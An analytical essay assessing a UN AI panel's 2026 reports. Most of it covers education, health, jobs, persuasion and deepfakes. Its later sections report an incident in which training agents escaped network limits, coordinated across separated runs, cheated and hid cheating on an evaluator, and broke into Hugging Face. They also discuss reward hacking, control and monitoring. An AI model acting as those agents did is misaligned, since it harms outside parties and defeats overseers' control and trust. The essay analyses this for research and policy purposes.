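The Panel argues that benefits in education depend heavily on teachers. About a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and roughly 40% had received training in it. A later trial in Türkiye followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Alp Sungu, who worked on that trial and an earlier one, told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough.

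### Eye screening in India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. The Panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for this damage, "saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness". It credits an existing network of clinics with making sure patients got follow-up treatment.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, confirm the number of people screened. To check the software's accuracy, they took a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites and had three American eye specialists grade each one. The software recognised 97% of the severe cases as severe and graded the other four as moderate, which still led to a referral. The sample had only 146 severe cases, though, so the true share of severe cases that the software fails to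 refer could be as high as about 2%.

Severe disease affected 3.7% of the sample. Applying that rate to 600,000 people, the researchers estimated that the programme had referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease.

They did not measure how many of those patients got treatment or kept their sight. The figure of "thousands" is the Panel's inference. It is plausible because about half of untreated eyes with the most advanced form of the disease go blind within five years, but it assumes that doctors would have missed these patients without AI. At the hospitals in the programme, specialists gave every patient a full examination anyway.

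The study does support the Panel's point about follow-up care. The software referred anyone with moderate or worse disease and anyone whose image it could not read, which came to more than a third of patients in the sample. A health service without enough eye doctors could not have coped with so many referrals.

### Weaker evidence for other benefits

In the executive summary, the Panel credits self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses and runs experiments, with a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery". But in the chapters, it describes a tenfold increase in data. A laboratory that collects data ten times faster will not necessarily find useful materials ten times faster.

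The Panel also describes an AI health assistant that was right in 93% of first consultations, compared with 85% for a foreign competitor. It does not name the product, and its source is a trade magazine article about a Russian company's own assistant.

In farming, the Panel points to systems that use weather data and satellite images to predict food shortages, so that governments or aid agencies can send money early. It cites evidence from 12 countries that households ate better and skipped fewer meals when help came early. Those gains may come mostly from the money. Researchers would have to compare these systems with older forecasting methods to find out what AI added.

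### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The Panel reports that American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, have seen "roughly 15% relative employment declines". It finds almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark.

The American figure comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the decline at 16% after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms; an earlier version estimated 13%. The August 2026 update (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) switched to a simpler comparison, which gave a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

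The 19% is the gap between employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs and where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers at the start, the most exposed jobs had about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace. Nearly half of that gap reflects growth in the other jobs.

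The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. There is no such gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

The Danish researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Their first paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found average time savings of 3% and ruled out effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026) again found no effect on either, even though most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. There was also no effect for early-career jobs, so age alone does not explain the difference from the United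 States.

The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the two teams also used different methods. The Americans compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, without knowing which firms used it. The Danes studied what happened to workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots. If all employers hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, the decline could appear in the American results but not in the Danish ones. An unrelated downturn in office jobs could also look like an effect of AI under the American method. Testing the Panel's explanation would require using the same method in both countries.

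Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in a third country, the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

The Panel is hopeful about new kinds of work. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Those jobs emerged over 78 years, however, so the figure offers little comfort to a graduate who cannot find a first job now. The Panel also warns about "AI washing", where companies exaggerate what AI does, and thinks this is a particular problem when companies blame layoffs on AI.

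### Why growth forecasts differ so much

The Panel writes that economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude". It cites the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, a survey of experts by Karger and colleagues, and a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh. Two of these sources use total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

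| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI's total effect on productivity over ten years | At most 0.71% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI's total effect on world output over a decade | 7% |
| Karger and colleagues | Yearly US productivity growth by 2030 | 1.2%, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly |
| Korinek and Suh | Output if AI automates all work | About ten times higher |

These numbers are hard to compare. The survey's 1.2% is a yearly rate that would add up to about 13% over ten years, so it is further from Acemoglu's estimate than it looks. The Panel's main text also describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth as a whole. If the footnote is right, some of that growth would have happened without AI.

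Most of the spread comes from assumptions about how much work AI will do and how quickly firms will adopt it. If AI cuts the cost of each task it does by 15%, the total saving is 0.75% when it does 5% of the economy's tasks and 7.5% when it does half of them. Bottlenecks matter too. A program that AI writes in an hour still takes a month to reach the customer if testing takes a month.

Better predictions of AI's capabilities would resolve only a small part of this disagreement. Most of it in the survey was among experts considering the same scenario for AI progress, who mainly differed on how the economy would respond.

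Fortune (2026) reports that the economists Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson have also been arguing about this in public for months, and that Acemoglu's models produce far lower estimates of productivity.

The Panel thinks weak results today don't rule out large gains later, because firms have to spend on training, data and new ways of working before their output rises. The same delay occurred with computers. But this argument makes optimistic forecasts hard to test, since their supporters can always say the gains are still on the way.

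### Who builds AI, and who can shape it

The United Nations report gives two measures of how concentrated AI development was in 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced fewer than twice as many notable models, so computing power is an imperfect guide to who builds AI. The first row covers only known clusters and shows where the machines are, not who uses them. The second row counts all notable models equally, regardless of capability. The rest of the world is still far behind on both measures.

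Private companies built 91% of the notable AI models. At several stages of their supply chain, a single firm holds at least 80% of the world market, such as ASML for the most advanced chipmaking machines and NVIDIA for chip design. The Panel worries that firms this dominant could charge very high prices, and that governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI.

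The Panel distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to shape it. A country has access if its people can use a foreign chatbot, and capacity if it also has the computing power, skilled people and public institutions to adapt AI systems, test them and influence the rules. If a health ministry without this capacity builds its services on a foreign model, it cannot check the model properly, and the provider could change or withdraw it.

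Models that anyone can download solve part of this problem. The ministry could keep patient data at home, and nobody could take the model away. But users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The Panel describes this trade-off and does not recommend either kind of model.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, similarly said at the launch that the benefits go where institutions, skills and data already exist, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He added that these realities were now "independently verified". That is too strong, because the Panel reviewed other people's research but did not verify it.

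Language is one of the clearest examples of the divide. AI models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 more have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them. It also cites recent studies in which the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing.

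Poor translation can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A government that tests a chatbot only in English could miss both problems.

### Persuasion and flattery

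The Panel's main evidence on persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) by Hackenburg and colleagues. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models, covering 19 models and 707 issues in total. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's opinions and checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if a model normally moved opinion by 10 points, a 51% improvement would raise that to about 15.

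The Panel sensibly concludes from this that developers' choices largely determine how persuasive a model is. It is also right to worry about truth. In the research it cites, people rated 15% to 40% of the claims from persuasive models as likely misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. But the Panel strongly emphasizes "personalized" persuasion, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals mattered less than training and instructions.

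It's also easier to persuade people in an experiment, where they have agreed to have the conversation. A political campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

AI models can also tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on people's preferences can make it sycophantic. The Panel considers this especially dangerous for people with paranoid or suicidal thoughts.

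In the executive summary, the Panel links chatbot flattery to "documented deaths". The chapters are more careful, reporting that families have alleged in court that chatbots contributed to suicides. The courts had not established that flattery caused the deaths. The Panel also reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person, and that at least 24% of American adults use them for therapy or companionship.

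### Deepfakes and children's rights

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Researchers found 82 that impersonated public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Because deepfakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which the Panel calls the "liar's dividend".

The report is inconsistent about how much deepfakes have affected elections. One chapter refers to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but a later case study notes that some experts dispute AI's role. The case study's most dramatic example is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. The dispute in Romania was largely about whether a social media platform had promoted one candidate, which is a different problem from deepfakes.

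The Panel writes in one place that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. Elsewhere it gives that figure only for deepfake pornography, which is probably what the figure refers to.

The evidence of harm to children is stronger. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse.

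The Panel still opposes a complete ban on generative AI for minors. It argues that a ban would block useful tools in education and health and leave adults unprotected. Instead, it wants laws that push companies to build safer systems. This position is close to a policy recommendation, which the Panel's mandate does not allow.

AI can also threaten privacy by making it cheap to monitor a whole population, and biased systems can discriminate. The Panel points out that people have trouble challenging an AI system's decisions in court when nobody can explain them.

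### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how much AI raises the risk of chemical or biological attacks by non-state groups
- AI's full environmental cost
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
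- whether rules and other governance tools work in practice
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

This list is candid, but the Panel did not always take it into account elsewhere in the report. The Panel admits that researchers poorly understand how conversations between individuals and AI affect society's ability to tell truth from falsehood. Yet in the chapter on democracy, it calls the erosion of that ability one of the "foundational threats to democratic society". The Panel may turn out to be right, but it should have described this threat as a serious possibility.

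### How balanced is the report?

The Panel promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as weighing the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". It does not promise equal space for benefits and risks, and the report gives much more to risks. Only one of the report's eight cross-cutting findings and one of its seven domain chapters are mainly about benefits, while the chapter on the economy is mixed. The finding and chapter on benefits take up about three of the 36 pages between the executive summary and the references, though other parts mention benefits too. The Panel's web page for the report highlights a "central warning" and has no equivalent statement about opportunities.

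The report's greater number of pages on risk doesn't make it pessimistic by the Panel's definition, since serious risks may need more explanation. It is better to judge the report by whether it treats good and bad news with equal care. It mostly does, partly because it exaggerates both. It overstates what researchers know about the eye screening and the self-driving laboratories, and about deepfakes in elections.

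The Panel nearly always explains what a benefit depends on, but it often describes a harm without estimating how common it is. Over a billion people use chatbots every week, but readers cannot tell from the report whether severe psychological harm affects one user in a thousand or one in a million. A government would need at least a rough estimate to decide how strict its rules should be.

The Panel also gives little attention to the harm of going without AI. In a district with no eye specialist, for example, people with diabetes may go blind because nobody screened them, and a government that delays a good screening tool is partly responsible.

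## What have the Panel's thematic briefs found?

The Panel appears to have published only two thematic briefs by early December 2026. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September. It examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The second, published in November, is about how countries can build the capacity to use AI.

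### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that runs a large online library of AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but the company did not yet know which model powered them. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

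On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had happened "during evaluation of our models". OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. The other was more capable and had no public name. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later described it as "an internal-only prototype" and deactivated it.

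OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, along with a 38-page technical report. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated from outside.

The break-in was part of a longer episode, which the Panel dates from May to July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and communicated with agents in runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents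 advance* (2026).

The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This explanation comes from *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay by two researchers who are generally sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe.

The Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, and did not investigate the incident itself. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to a summary in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is unusually good evidence for an AI incident, but most of it comes from inside the company responsible.

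### Were the conditions for loss of control present?

The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

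The evidence is clearest for the environment. OpenAI's restrictions failed, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in.

The agents were also able to break into Hugging Face, a technology company, over a weekend. The attack left more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company caught the agents within days. Kapoor and Narayanan call the agents "incompetent at hiding their traces". To be more dangerous, an agent would need to stay hidden after breaking in. Kapoor and Narayanan also report that security specialists did not see the incidents as a new milestone in AI capability.

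Whether the agents had a misaligned goal depends on how broadly the term is defined. The Panel explains two relevant problems with training. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that awards the score. The agents' behaviour mostly looks like that of a student who steals the answers to an exam, which is badly wrong, but who still only wants to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly describes models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", a phrase about their methods more than their aims.

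This explanation fits less well with the Panel's finding that some agents risked getting no reward at all to benefit the group, and called this a "sacrifice". An agent that only pursued its own score would not do that. Training may have given these agents a goal that OpenAI never intended, or they may have been reproducing teamwork they had learned from human writing, but the incident isn't enough to tell which.

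Bengio's contrast with a laboratory is only partly right. The agents were being trained and tested on cybersecurity tasks at an AI developer, so hacking was less surprising than it would have been from an agent that books flights. But Hugging Face's systems were real, and nobody there had agreed to take part in a test. The incident gave the Panel the clear example from outside the laboratory that the Preliminary Report had lacked, though it doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

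By the Panel's own definition, the loss of control was partial. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but people did stop them.

### Careless security or faulty training?

The Panel offers two explanations of the incident. The first, which it calls the "default interpretation", is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards in general are not keeping up with capabilities. The second, which it considers "more insidious and grave", is that current training methods may give agents their own goals, and that the agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

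Both explanations can be true. If the break-in required all three of Bengio's conditions, better security or better training could each have prevented it. The difference matters more for the future. Companies can prevent most repeats with existing methods if careless security was the main problem, but if training produces agents that look for ways around their limits, each new model will test those methods harder.

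OpenAI writes that it initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven the intrusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still thought the company's August report treated the problem as "mostly prosaic", which he considered a mistake. He also noted that METR quoted the agents' reasoning word for word, while OpenAI's report included almost none of it.

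Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar split between professions. AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while security practitioners mostly saw companies skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the security view and would put additional money into control, which means restricting and monitoring agents whatever their goals are. But they don't consider control a solved problem, because the methods have to improve as the agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

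Careless security is the better-supported explanation for the break-in itself, since known methods would apparently have stopped it. Other cases strengthen the concern about training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and evaluation. The models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted online services in some cases, and in others they posted material on outside websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam".

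The number of cases makes it unlikely that one badly designed test was to blame. Careless security could still explain them, because the same weak safeguards may have allowed them all. Kapoor and Narayanan also refer to incidents at Anthropic, which trains its models separately. Similar behaviour at a second company is better evidence that something in current training methods encourages it.

### Does "misalignment" let the company off?

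Some experts reject the Panel's whole approach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel presents a company's failure as a mystery about a model. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because harmful shortcuts become the logical choice when agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules.

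That is close to a description of reward hacking, so the two sides agree on more of the mechanism than the article suggests. OpenAI's August account has a section on difficult tasks "without a safe exit", which points to the same problem. The two sides disagree mainly about responsibility. The Panel addresses this in a note on terminology, quoted by Tucker and colleagues, which says that the agents' behaviours "follow from deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. But the critics have a point about the prose. They quote a sentence in which "agent activity" makes software fail, and a reader could easily forget who built the agents and let them run.

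Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel comparing some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. They say the text only reflects what is plausible given a model's training data and input, and that nobody should infer intentions from it.

An agent's written reasoning cannot prove an intention, so the Panel's claim that agents can "knowingly" break instructions is hard to establish. But investigators can confirm from the agents' actions that they cheated and tried to cover it up, without deciding whether they had intentions. The written reasoning can also help predict an agent's next action, even if it is an unreliable account of why the agent acts.

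In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) apply the same criticism to the official inquiries into OpenAI, including one by the US Federal Trade Commission. They warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour rather than management's decisions could end up helping the company defend itself.

However, a company can be responsible for a problem that nobody has fully solved. The owner of a chemical plant is liable for a leak even if no engineer can guarantee that the plant will never leak. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that companies should likewise be liable for what their AI agents do, and that preventing future incidents will still take new research. This seems more convincing than treating misalignment and corporate negligence as alternatives.

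In the passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the Panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It lists the difficulties of proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. It also considers how insurers could encourage companies to be careful. The critics think liability deserved more prominence because it would justify action without reference to catastrophe.

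### What the Panel declined to predict

The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, it says that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

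That restraint is right, because researchers could estimate even the rate of incidents like this one only if they knew how many agent runs took place, how many went wrong and how that proportion changes as models improve. The figure of 1,200 agents that exchanged messages is only part of that calculation.

The press release is less restrained. It says that the incident "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The next sentence answers that question by saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The incident doesn't support that answer very well. If OpenAI neglected basic security, then the traditional model was never properly in place, and its failure is little evidence of how well it works when a company follows it.

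Kapoor and Narayanan interpret the agents' behaviour more hopefully, as support for their view that AI develops gradually enough for people to notice problems early. The behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. The natural objection is that, as the Panel found, more capable systems can hide their actions better. People only learn about the agents they catch, so the known cases would involve clumsy agents whether or not better ones had gone unnoticed.

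### Safeguards from other industries

The Panel looks to aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity for ways to manage dangerous systems. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who specialises in AI engineering, named three practices in the Panel's press release: incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.

Incident reporting helps because one organisation may see a fault only once. An airline may ignore a single odd instrument failure, but a regulator that hears of ten will investigate. The Panel argues that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every pattern. An example of what happens without a duty to report came in the summer. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about another case in which agents had taken over someone else's website.

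METR's investigation provided some independent scrutiny, but METR worked on OpenAI's premises for a few days and with OpenAI's cooperation. Official air accident investigators usually have legal powers and do not depend on the airline's goodwill.

Defence in depth means layering safeguards on the assumption that any single one will sometimes fail. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred, provided that their failures are unrelated. The comparison with other industries is weakest here because, unlike a crack in an aircraft wing, an agent can search for a weakness that defeats several safeguards at once and, as in this incident, exchange messages with other agents.

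Lu similarly said that existing practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Lu wants assurance for the whole system, including everything around the AI.

### A matter of collective security?

The Panel thinks AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", and no longer just a question of how companies run themselves. At the UN, collective security usually means that states treat a threat to one as a concern for all and respond together. The Panel uses the term because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

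The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence of this, because both companies are American. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, does find an international element in the response to the break-in, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. The German website is a better example of a failure that crossed a border. The break-in could have had much wider effects if the agents had tampered with the public models on Hugging Face, which people download all over the world.

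So the Panel has shown that such failures can cross borders, but not that they already threaten the security of states. The evidence supports little more than "may be becoming". The phrase is also slightly awkward for a body that must stay out of military matters, though the incident was not military. Two days after the brief was published, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, according to a photo caption in Tech Policy Press.

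### Did the Panel avoid making recommendations?

The Panel says it reviews other industries' approaches as "possible options for decision-makers" and that it does not make recommendations. By that description, the brief stays within the Panel's mandate.

The publicity came closer to making a recommendation. In the press release, Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". This is one member's opinion, but the Panel chose to publish it, and the sentence appears twice in close succession. UN News then reported in a headline, which Global Issues reprinted, that the Panel "calls for stronger safeguards", so a government that read only the headline would think the Panel had made a recommendation.

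The choice of options can also steer readers. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power are all heavily regulated, so a minister who looks to them for ideas will probably conclude that AI needs heavy regulation too. That may well be right. Tucker and colleagues complain of a different bias, towards technical fixes and away from liability. No list can be completely neutral, but the Panel could make its list easier to judge by explaining how it chose the options and including the case against each.

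### Several routes to AI capacity

The November brief fits a part of the Panel's mandate that matters especially to developing countries. South Centre (2026), a policy organisation set up by developing countries, notes that the Panel is supposed to help inform and improve efforts to build AI capacity.

The Panel's main finding is that a country doesn't need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI. According to Xinhua, the Panel says a country can instead use existing AI systems, run or adapt models that anyone can download, or build smaller systems of its own. The choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. The Panel notes that the effect of frontier models on economy-wide productivity is still uncertain, while task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and farming.

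Adapting an existing model can be fairly cheap. The Panel thinks a country can build a useful language model from an open one, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It considers data the most reusable investment, and currently the least funded. Computer chips lose much of their value within a few years, but a good collection of recordings in a local language could help build a speech recogniser this year and test a different company's chatbot next year.

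Hugging Face's response to the break-in illustrates the value of having a model that an organisation can run itself. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. Commercial models could also block a health ministry or a central bank from investigating an attack.

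The Panel goes too far when it suggests that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks", in Xinhua's paraphrase. A government that uses a narrow system to detect crop disease avoids the risks of giving a powerful agent access to its own networks, but not the risks from agents that other people run. The owners of the German website, for example, were affected by a frontier model without having to adopt one. The best argument against the Panel's claim is its own September brief, which warns about failures that cross borders.

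### Languages, and what the usual counts miss

The November brief returns to the language gaps that the Panel described in July. According to UNIN, it adds that people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some of the affected languages.

The Panel wants countries to build their own sets of test questions with native speakers. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that it wants these tests to cover dialects and to be run before a public service starts using a model. This is one of the more practical ideas in either brief, because writing a few hundred good test questions costs far less than training a model, and the country can reuse them whenever a supplier offers a new version.

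The Panel also warns that computing power, models and the number of people trained "tell only part of the story", as UNIN puts it. These measures are popular because they are easy to count. Morocco, for instance, plans to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030. That total will not show how many find work that uses their skills, or how many emigrate, as many of the Panel's own members have.

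Figures that Boechat takes from coverage of the brief show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People offline in 2026 | About 2 billion, or 24% of the world's population |
| Working-age people who used generative AI, April–June 2026 | 28.8% in the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South |
| OECD countries with a body responsible for AI in the public sector | 83% |
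| OECD countries that require a risk assessment before deployment | 39% |

Oversight looks more than twice as common when judged by the number of responsible bodies as when judged by the number of countries that require a risk assessment. The countries counted are mostly rich, so poor countries are not the only ones with weak institutions. The figures on AI use are similarly limited, because they don't show whether it made anyone better off. A country could close its gap in AI use with the Global North even if its people were using chatbots that work badly in their language.

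The Panel doesn't seem to offer a better single measure, which is understandable because the quality of an institution is hard to quantify. But governments and donors will probably keep counting chips and certificates until they have an alternative.

The press presented this brief as advice too. Boechat writes that the Panel "urged" countries to build suitable systems and "recommends" adapting existing technology. Xinhua mostly reports what countries "can" do, which is closer to the wording it quotes from the Panel. The brief does favour some choices, such as testing in local languages, but few governments are likely to object to these.

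### Speed and scope compared with the annual report

| | Preliminary Report | September brief | November brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 1 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 20–22 November 2026 |
| **Time taken** | 17 weeks from the Panel's first meeting | 67 days from Hugging Face's disclosure, 26 from OpenAI's full account | At most about two months after the previous brief, if the Panel worked on one at a time |
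| **Subject** | Seven broad domains | One incident, and one route to loss of control | How countries can build AI capacity |
| **Main evidence** | Existing research | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | Existing research and national examples |

Without the September brief, governments would have waited until 2027 for the Panel's view of the incident. Its narrow subject also let the members explain how training can produce bad behaviour, whereas the Preliminary Report had mostly said that such behaviour exists.

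The Panel published the brief quickly, before all the facts were out. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also sent training and evaluation data to third parties' services, according to Newsroom America. The Panel plans to publish updated versions of the brief and keep a list of earlier ones, according to its web page.

The November brief was less urgent, because the gaps in language and skills it describes have existed for years and will still be there in 2027. Its timing seems to have had more to do with diplomacy. It came out just before the AI safety summit in Barbados, as the September brief had come out when world leaders were in New York. Publishing before a big meeting helps the Panel find readers, but it also means that the Panel's deadlines can depend on the diplomatic calendar, whether or not the evidence is ready.

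## How have governments received the Panel?

Nearly all the governments that spoke about the Panel at the UN in 2026 welcomed it. The main exception was the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel's members. Supporters disagree about what the Panel is for, and so far they have backed it mostly in speeches.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

No state asked for a vote on the founding resolution in August 2025, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 members. According to the UN (2026), 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian member, but the UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

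The remaining 72 of the 193 member states, or 37%, took no recorded position. Some may have lost their right to vote, which happens when a state owes the UN at least two full years of contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that three states had just paid enough to get below that limit. Other delegations may have been absent, or may have preferred not to choose publicly between the United States and the majority.

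The 72 states that did not vote were not necessarily opponents. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 countries, spoke in favour of the appointments that day. Only 121 states recorded a position, and many of them, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, are outside the bloc, so well over a dozen of the bloc's members did not vote.

It's not obvious why the consensus broke down. The same US administration was in office in August and February, and in August it forced a vote on a different text, so it could easily have forced one on the Panel too. In February its delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the problem was partly the members or how António Guterres had chosen them. But the main American argument, that AI is not the UN's business, applied just as well in August and would have been more convincing then, before the Assembly had created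 the Panel.

### The American case

AP reports that Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, AI will decide economic and strategic competition this century, and the United States should develop it with "like-minded nations". She said the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

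The Panel has no authority over AI, and authoritarian governments have no formal way to change its reports.

The objection is stronger if it is about the rules that could follow from the Panel's scientific work. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, and a report that defines the problems for every government can shape the rules that some of them later write. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, but any rules would burden states very unevenly because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A government that expects to lose the argument over rules therefore has good reason to object early.

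Guterres's later remarks give this worry some support. When the Preliminary Report came out, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News, and warned that they would have less say if AI advanced without shared rules. The Panel had not made a recommendation, but Guterres, who chose its members, was using its report to argue for action.

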